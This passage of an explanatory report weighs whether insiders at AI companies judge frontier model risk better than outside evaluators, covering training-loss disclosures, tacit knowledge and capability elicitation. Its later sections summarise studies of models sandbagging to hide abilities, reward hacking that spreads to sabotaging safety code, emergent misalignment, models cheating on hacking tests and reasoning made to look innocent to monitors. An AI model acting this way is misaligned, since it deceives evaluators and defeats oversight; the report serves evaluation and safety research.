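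Outsiders also made estimates without Anthropic's records. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from before the Mythos Preview announcement, put the speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at around 1.6 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold acceleration of staff labour very unlikely. These estimates are closer to METR's later doubling than the staff's twelvefold figure is. The closeness is partly luck, because an engineer's speed and the growth of a model's abilities are different quantities. Still, outsiders who thought about bottlenecks were not obviously in a worse position to make estimates than insiders who reported how fast they felt they were working.

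### What public scores had already shown

Public data were enough to find an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two years before, with the speed-up starting in April 2024. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures and checked which best predicted data left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four, and attributed this to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

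METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it already includes almost all of the period of faster growth that Epoch found. The speedup METR reported at Anthropic was a further increase. Outsiders could date the earlier speedup from public scores alone, but the one at Anthropic was recent, and much of the evidence for it came from models they couldn't test.

The internal evidence surprised some informed people. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Moving from that range to about two is a large revision. But the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR published, and Mowshowitz adds that insiders had been saying loudly for some time that progress was speeding up. So part of the surprise came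 from people doubting what the companies had already said, and METR's study gave them a reason to believe it.

### Guessing how much computation a model took

Companies also usually keep secret a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make it. Outsiders estimate it from clues such as the price of using the model, the chips the company has and how capable the model is.

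On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published information that outsiders could use to check their estimates of training compute. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of the models took considerably less. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology report, McCandlish acknowledged that disclosure put the company at a competitive disadvantage but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

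Within a day, one sentence from the company had led an outsider to revise several linked estimates. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) worried that agreements that limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters would miss capable models. Vladimir Nesov, who had previously guessed that early Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, replied by halving the estimated hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. Nesov also cut the estimated number of parameters the model uses at each step from 650 billion to 450 billion.

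As Nesov noted, the word "most" in that sentence leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more than 10^26 operations. So an outsider who had estimated that Mythos Preview used about 10^27 would not know whether that was wrong. Kaplan's remark that public estimates tend to be too high is only weak evidence against the estimate, because a general tendency may not hold for the largest model in the range.

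The usual reason for such errors is probably efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about six each year. If a capability needs X operations today, then t years from now it will need about

X / 6^t

A model that would have taken 10^27 operations to train with one year's methods would take about 1.7 × 10^26 with the next year's, and 2.8 × 10^25 a year after that. An outsider who estimates a very capable model's compute from its capabilities, assuming last year's efficiency, will overestimate it sixfold. Sixfold is an average across the field, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. METR saw Anthropic's own estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them, so outsiders have only the field average.

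These mistakes matter less for judging a released model, since outsiders can test its abilities without knowing how much compute was used to train it, than for predicting who else could build one and for writing laws. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models. A legislator who believed the public estimates would have expected this threshold to cover most of the leading Claude models. McCandlish said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, and since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower. Regulators needed a number from the company to see the problem, though not its opinion of how dangerous the models were.

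### Two companies publish their training curves

Kaplan's post was a reply to OpenAI, whose chief scientist had published data on November 22 of a kind that AI companies had rarely shared. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing the measurements would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this drawback.

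The measurements were of pretraining loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right piece a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Outsiders usually can't measure this loss because they need the model as it was before its later training.

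*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The analysis of OpenAI's figures took two days. Before the month was over, METR staff had identified the trend and its turning point and listed the further data they wanted, without visiting the company.

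Kaplan then published Anthropic's curve along with AECI scores, including scores for three models that Anthropic had not released. The figures below come from 机器之心's report.

| Model | Public by December 4? | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Yes | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Yes | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August | No | 0.238 | 175.8 |
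| Internal model, September | No | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | No | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's internal November model was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The internal models gained 10.5 points from August to November, and at that pace 6.9 points is about two months of progress. If 1.5 points is about a month of progress, as Mowshowitz estimated earlier, the gap is more than four months. Outsiders now know the gap in points, but they can't convert it into time without estimating how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which is the question METR spent eleven weeks on.

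The table also shows why loss can't replace tests of the finished model. The August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower AECI score. The mismatch is clearer in OpenAI's older models, where GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on the AECI, against 149 for o3. Reinforcement learning after pretraining had made o3 much more capable, and pretraining loss doesn't measure that gain.

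The sevenfold faster fall in OpenAI's loss therefore does not mean that its models are improving seven times faster. METR's analysis found no comparable acceleration in the capability index. Pachocki and Kaplan, who have access to some of the best internal data, disagree about how much weight to give loss. Pachocki wants companies to use it as a central measure for deciding when to slow down. Kaplan would keep it as an early warning and add measures of finished models, partly because a company could make its loss look worse with almost no effect on its products.

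### What disclosure would settle

Most of this advantage is data that a developer could share, such as index scores, deployment dates, headcounts, compute totals and loss curves. A competent outsider can use this data quickly with some help from the developer's staff. The main obstacle is that sharing it might help competitors, and both companies accepted some of that risk in late 2026.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. METR had planned to check the compute figure, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Numbers that the company chooses and calculates are useful, but outsiders who can't see the underlying records can't tell whether another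 way of counting would give a different answer.

Full disclosure would leave other parts of the question open. No record at Anthropic shows how much a one-point gain on the index matters, how much of the speedup AI caused, or whether gains on graded tasks will carry over into open-ended research. McCandlish, responding to METR's study, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". A government that deferred to Anthropic on these questions would get better-informed guesses, but the people making them disagree with one another.

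Insiders also have internal data only from their own company. Anthropic has no index score for OpenAI's unreleased November model, and McCandlish acknowledges not knowing what other developers use to train their models. Kaplan's comparison between the companies is uneven because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models only in their public ones. Both companies have committed to letting outside evaluators work inside them, and Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to its internal risk teams'. An evaluator with such access at both companies could chart a capability trend using internal data from both, which neither company's staff can do.

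## Practical knowledge gained from running large training runs

METR had Anthropic's records but still needed Anthropic's researchers to explain them. People who train large models develop habits and intuitions that they don't write down. If judging a model's danger requires this knowledge, outsiders would depend on insiders even after reading every record. Practical knowledge is therefore more likely to be a lasting advantage than early access or internal data.

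### What written instructions leave out

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that people who can ride a bicycle cannot say how they keep their balance. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi (1966) summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell" and argued that science also depends on such knowledge.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied this kind of practical knowledge in laboratories building a new type of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970, and a year later Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reported that nobody interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone. The groups that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with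 one. Another group built what looked like an exact copy, but could not make it work and gave up.

Collins later explained one cause in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The wire from a heavy capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current) would stop the laser from working. Circuit diagrams don't show wire length, so people who had only the diagram put the capacitor on the bench, while people who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold it up near the electrode.

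This know-how can be explained in two sentences, so it stopped being tacit once somebody understood it. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on through personal contact.

| Kind | Why the newcomer lacks it | How the newcomer can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it secret, or a journal has no room for it | The expert tells or shows it |
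| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't think to mention it, and the newcomer doesn't know to ask | They watch each other work |
| Ostensive | Words and pictures don't convey it | The expert points to it |
| Unrecognised | The expert doesn't know that it matters | They work together, or science later explains it |
| Uncognizable | Nobody knows how they do it, as with speaking one's native language | Long apprenticeship |

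Engineers could pass on the first three kinds by answering questions and showing their work, so any lasting advantage would have to come from knowledge that is unrecognised or uncognizable.

Collins's example was a measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. For about 20 years, a Moscow group had reported that they died away very slowly, and no Western laboratory could match the result. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit succeeded. The Moscow physicist came back in 1999, and after another week the measurement worked. The Glasgow team had learned to hang the crystal on a very short thread and to grease the thread, sometimes by running it behind an ear. They had also learned to keep trying for days after they would once have stopped. It took three weeks of working together to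 pass on a skill that the publications had not conveyed. Collins found no sign of uncognizable knowledge in the exchange, because both groups already shared the general language of science. An outsider with solid training in machine learning is in much the same position at an AI company.

### Bomb designers and what they could calculate

The best-known argument that tacit knowledge matters for dangerous technology concerns nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a sense be uninvented. A later version of the study, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. Designers said that a newcomer with the right physics background needs five years to become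 useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

The history of nuclear weapons also supports this. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the first American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain took five years, even with more than twenty veterans of the American project. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. Both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, so the delays don't measure design skill alone. Some of the designers also wanted to prevent a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress how much they learned from tests.

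In the same history, people also judged the danger before they could build the weapon. Physicists calculated that an atomic bomb could be at least a thousand times as powerful as a chemical one, though a chemist had argued that it would be only a tenth as effective. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end all life on Earth. Calculations from well-established nuclear physics showed that this was implausible. At that point, most of the practical problems that later occupied thousands of staff at Los Alamos had not yet come up.

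The comparison with AI is limited because those physicists had a theory that told them how much energy a chain reaction would release, while no comparable theory predicts what a model will be able to do, or tend to do, after a given training run. AI researchers therefore have to rely more on experience, which gives people who have run many large training runs some advantage in judging models as well as in building them.

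### Doing the work and judging it

How much a risk assessor gains from having run large training runs depends on which kind of expertise the assessor needs. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough skill to add to a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough understanding to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do that work and to analyse it. Collins, for example, learned to discuss gravitational-wave physics well enough to pass for an expert, though he could not run the experiments or do the mathematics, according to a review in American Scientist.

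An assessor checking a developer's safety claims mainly needs interactional expertise. The Glasgow physicists correctly came to believe the Moscow result after only a few days in Russia, about a year before they could reproduce it. They judged it by how carefully their hosts worked and whether suggested changes had the predicted effects. METR's staff could check an Anthropic researcher's account of a training measurement in much the same way.

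But people acquire interactional expertise by talking to practitioners, and practitioners can be evasive. In the laser study, scientists described answering a visitor's questions truthfully while volunteering nothing, and one admitted to having always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Assessors who rely on interviews are vulnerable to this tactic because they may not know what to ask. Access to raw logs and time to sit with staff as they work would reduce the problem.

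### What staff learn during a run

People who train large models gain practical knowledge in at least five areas, and the most tacit parts of it seem the least relevant to catastrophic risk.

| What staff learn | Tacit, or only unpublished? | Does it bear on catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting instability | Partly tacit | Hardly; it helps the run succeed |
| Choosing data mixes | Mostly unpublished | A little, where the data include dangerous material |
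| Reading early signs of a new ability | Some of each | Yes |
| Noticing reward gaming | Some of each | Yes |
| Combining safety training with reinforcement learning | Mostly unpublished | Yes |

During pretraining, engineers watch the loss, which should fall steadily. If it suddenly jumps, they must decide whether to wait or to go back to a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved earlier in the run) and continue with smaller adjustments. Deciding well takes practice. A bad decision wastes weeks of computing, but it doesn't make the finished model more dangerous.

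The data mix is the proportion of each kind of material in the training data, such as code, web text and mathematics. Companies compare mixes on small models before committing to one. Buck Shlegeris notes that even developers who publish their models' weights often keep the mix secret, and he doubts that this matters much for safety. One exception would be whether a company removed material useful for making biological weapons, which it could disclose with a list and a description of its filters.

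Staff can also test checkpoints during training. They may see a score start to rise after weeks of staying flat, or a model solve a problem in a way nobody expected. They can easily share the checkpoints and scores, but it is harder to convey their sense of which unusual results deserve a closer look. That judgment could matter a great deal if a new ability is dangerous.

Reward gaming occurs when a model earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to teach, for example by altering the tests that check its code. Engineers find it by reading records of the model's attempts, and over time they learn which tasks tend to produce it. This experience helps only if warnings reach someone who can act on them. The Hugging Face breach happened even though some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs.

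Not knowing how labs train their models has occasionally hurt outsiders. Shlegeris gives the example of the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training data. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before DeepMind published them, and knowing them would have helped outsiders forecast progress. But the laws fit in a few equations, so they were never tacit knowledge. Shlegeris thinks that none of the publicly known architecture changes since GPT-1 matter for understanding alignment.

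### What open logs contain

Some developers have published records that show outsiders how much of this knowledge can be written down. In 2022 Meta released the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 chips. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures in about two months. When the loss rose uncontrollably, the engineers lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also described the measurements they used to judge whether a checkpoint was healthy enough to restart from.

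After the sapphire study, Collins recommended that experimenters report how many attempts a result had taken and how hard it still was, so that others would know how long to keep trying. The OPT logbook comes close to doing this. Its readers learn that repeated failure is normal, which is part of what the Glasgow physicists had to learn from a visitor.

By 2024 Meta had automated much of the work with software. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Only three interruptions in that period needed significant manual intervention. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe the same process in bomb design, where people can now buy equipment to do what earlier teams had to work out by hand. But they doubt that this ever removes the need for skill altogether.

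More recent open projects publish much more than a diary. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. After a trillion tokens (pieces of text), the team noticed that the model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. They traced this to a mistake in how they set the starting values on different chips, and restarted the training. They spotted the problem because they knew from experience what score to expect, and anyone can now read about the mistake in the playbook.

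The US nonprofit Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, promising in *Olmo 3* full traceability back to the training data. The release included the data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. Wolfe notes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that anyone with enough chips could retrain the models from scratch. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released five smaller models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Wiggers (2026) explained in *Introducing Olmicro* that researchers had used an older suite of this kind to study how models memorise information and develop new capabilities. Outsiders can therefore practise recognising early signs of an ability, at least in small models.

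They get much less practice with large clusters. If chips fail at a constant rate r, then N chips running for d days suffer about

interruptions = r × N × d

Meta's figures give an interruption rate of r ≈ 0.00047 per chip per day. Ai2 later extended the reinforcement learning of its largest Olmo 3 model by 21 days on 224 chips, according to Data Phoenix's *Ai2's OLMo 3.1*. At Meta's rate, that extension would have been interrupted about twice in three weeks, while Meta's run was interrupted nearly eight times a day. So frontier engineers have far more experience keeping huge runs going. This experience is probably the hardest part of their know-how for an outsider to acquire, but it is of almost no use in judging whether the resulting model could help someone build a weapon.

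### Safety training that companies do not describe

Knowledge of how companies shape their models' behavior is much more relevant to catastrophic risk. Character training, for example, tries to give a model stable traits such as honesty, so that it behaves well in situations that no rule covers. Very little is public about how frontier companies do it. The details could matter because the model also goes through long reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks. If that comes later and rewards only results, it might erase or weaken the traits, or teach the model to display them only when it seems to be watched. Shlegeris thinks how companies combine the two kinds of training might be important for judging the threat from scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.

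Outsiders can do character training. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a working method and tests it on three open models with eleven personas. One of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper shows that the general technique can be written down, but readers still can't tell how closely it resembles what any company does to its best model.

A similar problem arises when companies and outside testers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. This might happen even when training grades only the final answer, because the same network writes both texts and a habit of making answers look good could carry over into the reasoning. How far this has happened in leading models depends on training details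 that Shlegeris would like to know and that companies mostly don't publish. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much reassurance to take from innocent-looking reasoning.

This knowledge can be written down, so it is not tacit in Polanyi's sense. A company could state in a page which parts of its training had access to the model's reasoning, for how long, and what changed when the company altered those parts.

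Companies have ordinary reasons for not publishing what they learn. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post based on public statements and conversations with current and former staff, suggests that lack of time explains much of the unpublished work. Many improvements are also small pieces of engineering that nobody thinks are worth a paper. Some motives may be commercial, such as wanting to be known as the only safe company or not wanting to publicise an unsolved problem. A former OpenAI employee wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished, while a researcher still there said that most of the work relevant to extinction risk was published. A senior researcher at Anthropic described staff as "generally very free to publish" but said that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort. This evidence is anecdotal, and it suggests that companies differ.

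It is also unclear how much the unpublished part would change an outsider's mind. Shlegeris knows company employees who moderately changed their views on misalignment after learning how their employer trains its models. Others reported that it made little difference.

### A discovery about training from outside

In 2025, researchers outside the frontier labs discovered that teaching a model one narrow bad habit can corrupt its behaviour in general. This suggests that people can make important discoveries about how training goes wrong without practical experience at the frontier.

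In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, further training on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each example, a user made an ordinary request and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

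Two comparisons helped explain the result. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so further training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned either when the user in the training examples had requested it for a computer security class. The misalignment seems to have depended on the assistant appearing to deceive the user.

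The team did not need experience training a frontier model from scratch, because OpenAI sold a service that let customers train GPT-4o further on their own examples. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) noted in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published had found it highly unexpected. A company may have seen the effect earlier without disclosing it, but outsiders were still able to find it.

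With fully open models, researchers can find the source of a bad behaviour as well as notice it. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, had used Ai2's open records of preference training, which shows a model examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested fixes that kept the broader gains in ability. Outsiders can't do this for a frontier company's models, because the training examples are secret.

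### What small runs may miss

Defenders of insiders can reply that none of this took place in a frontier training run. Olmo 3 lags behind the best models, as Wolfe acknowledges, and some behaviour may appear only in models capable enough to plan, notice tests or exploit complicated software. The original emergent misalignment experiment gives this some support, since the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one fairly large open model. But Turner and colleagues later used better training examples to produce it in a model with only half a billion parameters. Researchers can reproduce an effect in a small model once they know what to look for, but they might not have discovered it there.

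In an Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12 percent of the time. Outsiders could not have run this experiment on Anthropic's tasks, but they had already reported the general pattern. Anthropic's contribution was to show that the pattern could arise from realistic training.

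Scale limits what outsiders can learn from open runs. They may miss a danger that arises only in the largest runs, and they can't rule out such a danger by studying small models. The remedy is access to checkpoints and records from the large runs, which outsiders can use without having managed the chips themselves.

### Sharing records and hiring former staff

If a developer shared everything with a competent outsider, the outsider would gain most of the knowledge that bears on catastrophic risk. Descriptions of safety training, data filters, checkpoints and records of reward gaming are unpublished, but the developer could hand them over. Engineers could explain a good deal of the rest while they worked. They would probably still have some tacit knowledge they couldn't pass on, such as a feel for which anomalies deserve attention, because people don't always know what they are responding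 to. That gives them a lasting advantage, but nobody has measured how large it is or shown that it makes risk estimates more accurate.

Outsiders can also hire people who already have this practical knowledge. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI, and Britain's AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist. In Collins's study, laser-building knowledge also spread partly through such moves. Four of the twelve links through which it spread involved someone changing laboratories for a long period.

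A former employee brings only part of what a company knows. The British bomb team had worked in many divisions of Los Alamos and still lacked important skills, such as making crucibles that could hold molten plutonium, because none of its members had done that job. The knowledge also becomes outdated quickly. An engineer who left OpenAI before it trained its first reasoning model would have had no practice with the methods used to train it. Former staff keep their general judgment, but confidentiality agreements may stop them from describing a particular model.

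To judge a developer's account of its training, an institute might need only a few people with experience of large training runs who know what questions to ask, provided the developer lets them see the answers. Building a frontier model would require a large team of such people and many chips.

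## Skill at finding out what a model can do

Skill at elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model, is the last of the four advantages that insiders are supposed to have. Even someone who knows how a company trained a model has to test it to find out what it can do, and the first test rarely shows its best performance. If developers are much better at elicitation than anyone else, their tests will find dangers that other people's tests miss.

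### Why a failed test proves little

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may still have the ability if the tester did not bring it out, so a test score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform well. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the ability. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not. Under this definition, a tester can show that a model lacks an ability only by ruling out every reasonable prompt, and nobody can try them all.

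Bad luck can also hide an ability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For an ability that works 1 percent of the time, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

If a model succeeds at a task in about 1 percent of attempts, a tester who stops after ten will miss this ability about nine times out of ten. Ten failures in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a success rate as high as 26 percent. Three hundred failures lower that limit to about 1 percent, which may still be too high if an attacker can try thousands of times and needs to succeed only once. These limits apply only to the prompt and tools that the tester used, so failures with a poor prompt are little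 evidence about how the model would perform with a good one.

Evaluators need to check successes too. NIST, the US standards agency, tells them to watch for loopholes in their tasks, because a model that exploits one has not shown the ability they wanted to measure. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported in July 2026 that all five models examined by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took banned shortcuts in its hacking tests. When asked afterwards, the models called this behavior wrong less than half the time. UK AISI found the cheating with an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions, and it had checked the monitor against examples that staff identified by hand. The monitor can miss cases, so the institute's counts of cheating are also lower bounds.

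When several people test the same model, the highest valid result is the one that counts. If a student gets a model to write a working exploit and the developer's team can't, the model can write one, regardless of who had better access. An insider's report that a model can do something is therefore strong evidence, but a report that it can't is only as strong as the testers' effort to get the model to do it. Outsiders can judge that effort only if the company describes it.

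### What each method requires

There is no agreed standard for how much effort evaluators should put into finding out what a model can do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind aims for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort, but concedes that there will always be another way to improve a model's performance.

Testers have six main methods.

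| Method | Access | Computing | Skill | Who has all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Queries | Little | Knowledge of the subject, persistence | Anyone, once the model is public |
| Tools and scaffolds | Queries, and permission to connect software | Moderate; long tasks cost more | Software engineering | Evaluators, universities, many companies |
| Repeated attempts | Queries without a tight usage cap | Grows with every attempt | Little, if success is easy to recognise | Anyone who can pay |
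| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a service that trains the model for customers | From almost nothing to millions of dollars | Modest for imitation, high for reinforcement learning | The developer; anyone with skill if the weights are public |
| Removing refusals | A special version from the developer, or the weights | Modest | Moderate | The developer and testers it chooses; anyone with skill if the weights are public |
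| Reading activations | The weights, or a special connection | Modest | Research experience with model internals | The developer; universities if the weights are public |

A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes or divide a long job into parts. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow set of examples or tasks. It can be as simple as showing the model one good answer many times.

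Refusals can hide what a model can do, because a model that refuses to answer a question scores the same as one that can't answer it. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss on questions about creating biological threats, on which human experts score roughly 20 percent. The model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it outscored the experts. A foreign institute that could test only the public version of a closed model might record a zero for the same reason.

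Outsiders can use the first three methods on any released model, but the other three require published weights or special access from the developer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that new techniques go "surprisingly far" in improving results even without privileged access.

### Models trained to hide an ability

To check whether their methods work, testers need models with known but hidden abilities. Researchers make these by training a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, then ask a tester to recover the ability without it. The technique imitates sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during a test. A dishonest developer could use the same technique to deceive an outside auditor, much as Volkswagen fitted cars with software that hid their emissions during tests.

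In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues, mostly at Redwood Research and the University of Cambridge, trained small open models to imitate a much weaker model unless given a password. On tasks that called for long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the researchers trained on answers from a mediocre model instead, part of the ability often stayed hidden, however many examples they used.

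That last result matters more as models improve, because testers may be unable to write good examples of work they can't do themselves. They can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a right answer. This often worked too, but it failed on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it produced hardly any right answers to reward.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which testers also had to work out which models were hiding something. Researchers from UK AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The blue team received the weights but no information about the training.

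One sandbagger, Cedar, had learned to copy a weaker model so closely that its mistakes looked genuine. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it answered 8, but with the password it gave the correct answer, 11. The blue team spent up to 160 hours of staff time reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, strongly suspected all three honest models of sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team then got up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It caught Cedar after a single training example produced a large jump in scores, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

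Later analysis showed that training on one correct example of the relevant task would have restored the hidden abilities of both sandbaggers. Such training sometimes raised the scores of honest models as well, so a jump did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. A risk estimate can often do without that proof, because an assessor mainly needs to know what the model can do after the training.

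The blue team's failure does not clearly support either side of the argument about insiders. The team had the weights, so access alone was not enough. But it had little time, and the rules kept it from seeing training records that a real insider could have checked. Those records would probably have exposed Cedar within minutes. They might be much less useful against a model that had learned to sandbag without anyone intending it, which is the case that worries people most. Taylor and colleagues caution that such a model might also resist training better than a password-locked one does.

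In November 2026, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, a university group, found a case in which ordinary fine-tuning did badly. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, they studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They measured which heads tended to vary together when a model answered honestly and when it sandbagged. In all four models, sandbagging weakened the connections within groups of heads that normally varied together. The team switched off the heads that had lost the most connections, then trained a small adjustment in their place.

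They tried this on two Mistral models that other researchers had locked with a password. The figures are the percentage of correct answers without the password.

| Method | Base model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 57 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28 | 18 |
| Adjusting the selected heads | 52 | 52 |

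The new method easily beat fine-tuning, but five worked examples in a prompt, which anyone can write, did about as well as the new method or better. Worked examples did worst on another Mistral model, which had simply been instructed to underperform. They lowered its score on general knowledge questions from 24 to 16 percent, while fine-tuning raised it to 68 percent and the new method to 71. A tester who relied only on worked examples, or only on fine-tuning the whole model, would have badly underestimated one of the two models.

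These results also count against an argument in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025). A soft prompt is a string of numbers that takes the place of words at the start of the input and is tuned by the same mathematics that trains a model. The paper argues that a model cannot hide abilities from the process that trained it, because that process works directly on the model's internal machinery. Fine-tuning does too, but with a small number of examples it left much of the password-locked ability hidden. Soft prompts might have done better than fine-tuning, but nobody tried them on these models.

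Almost all of this research used open models, and much of it came from people outside the frontier companies. It shows that outsiders have the skill to develop elicitation methods. Without permission, however, they cannot check whether the methods work equally well on the largest closed models.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

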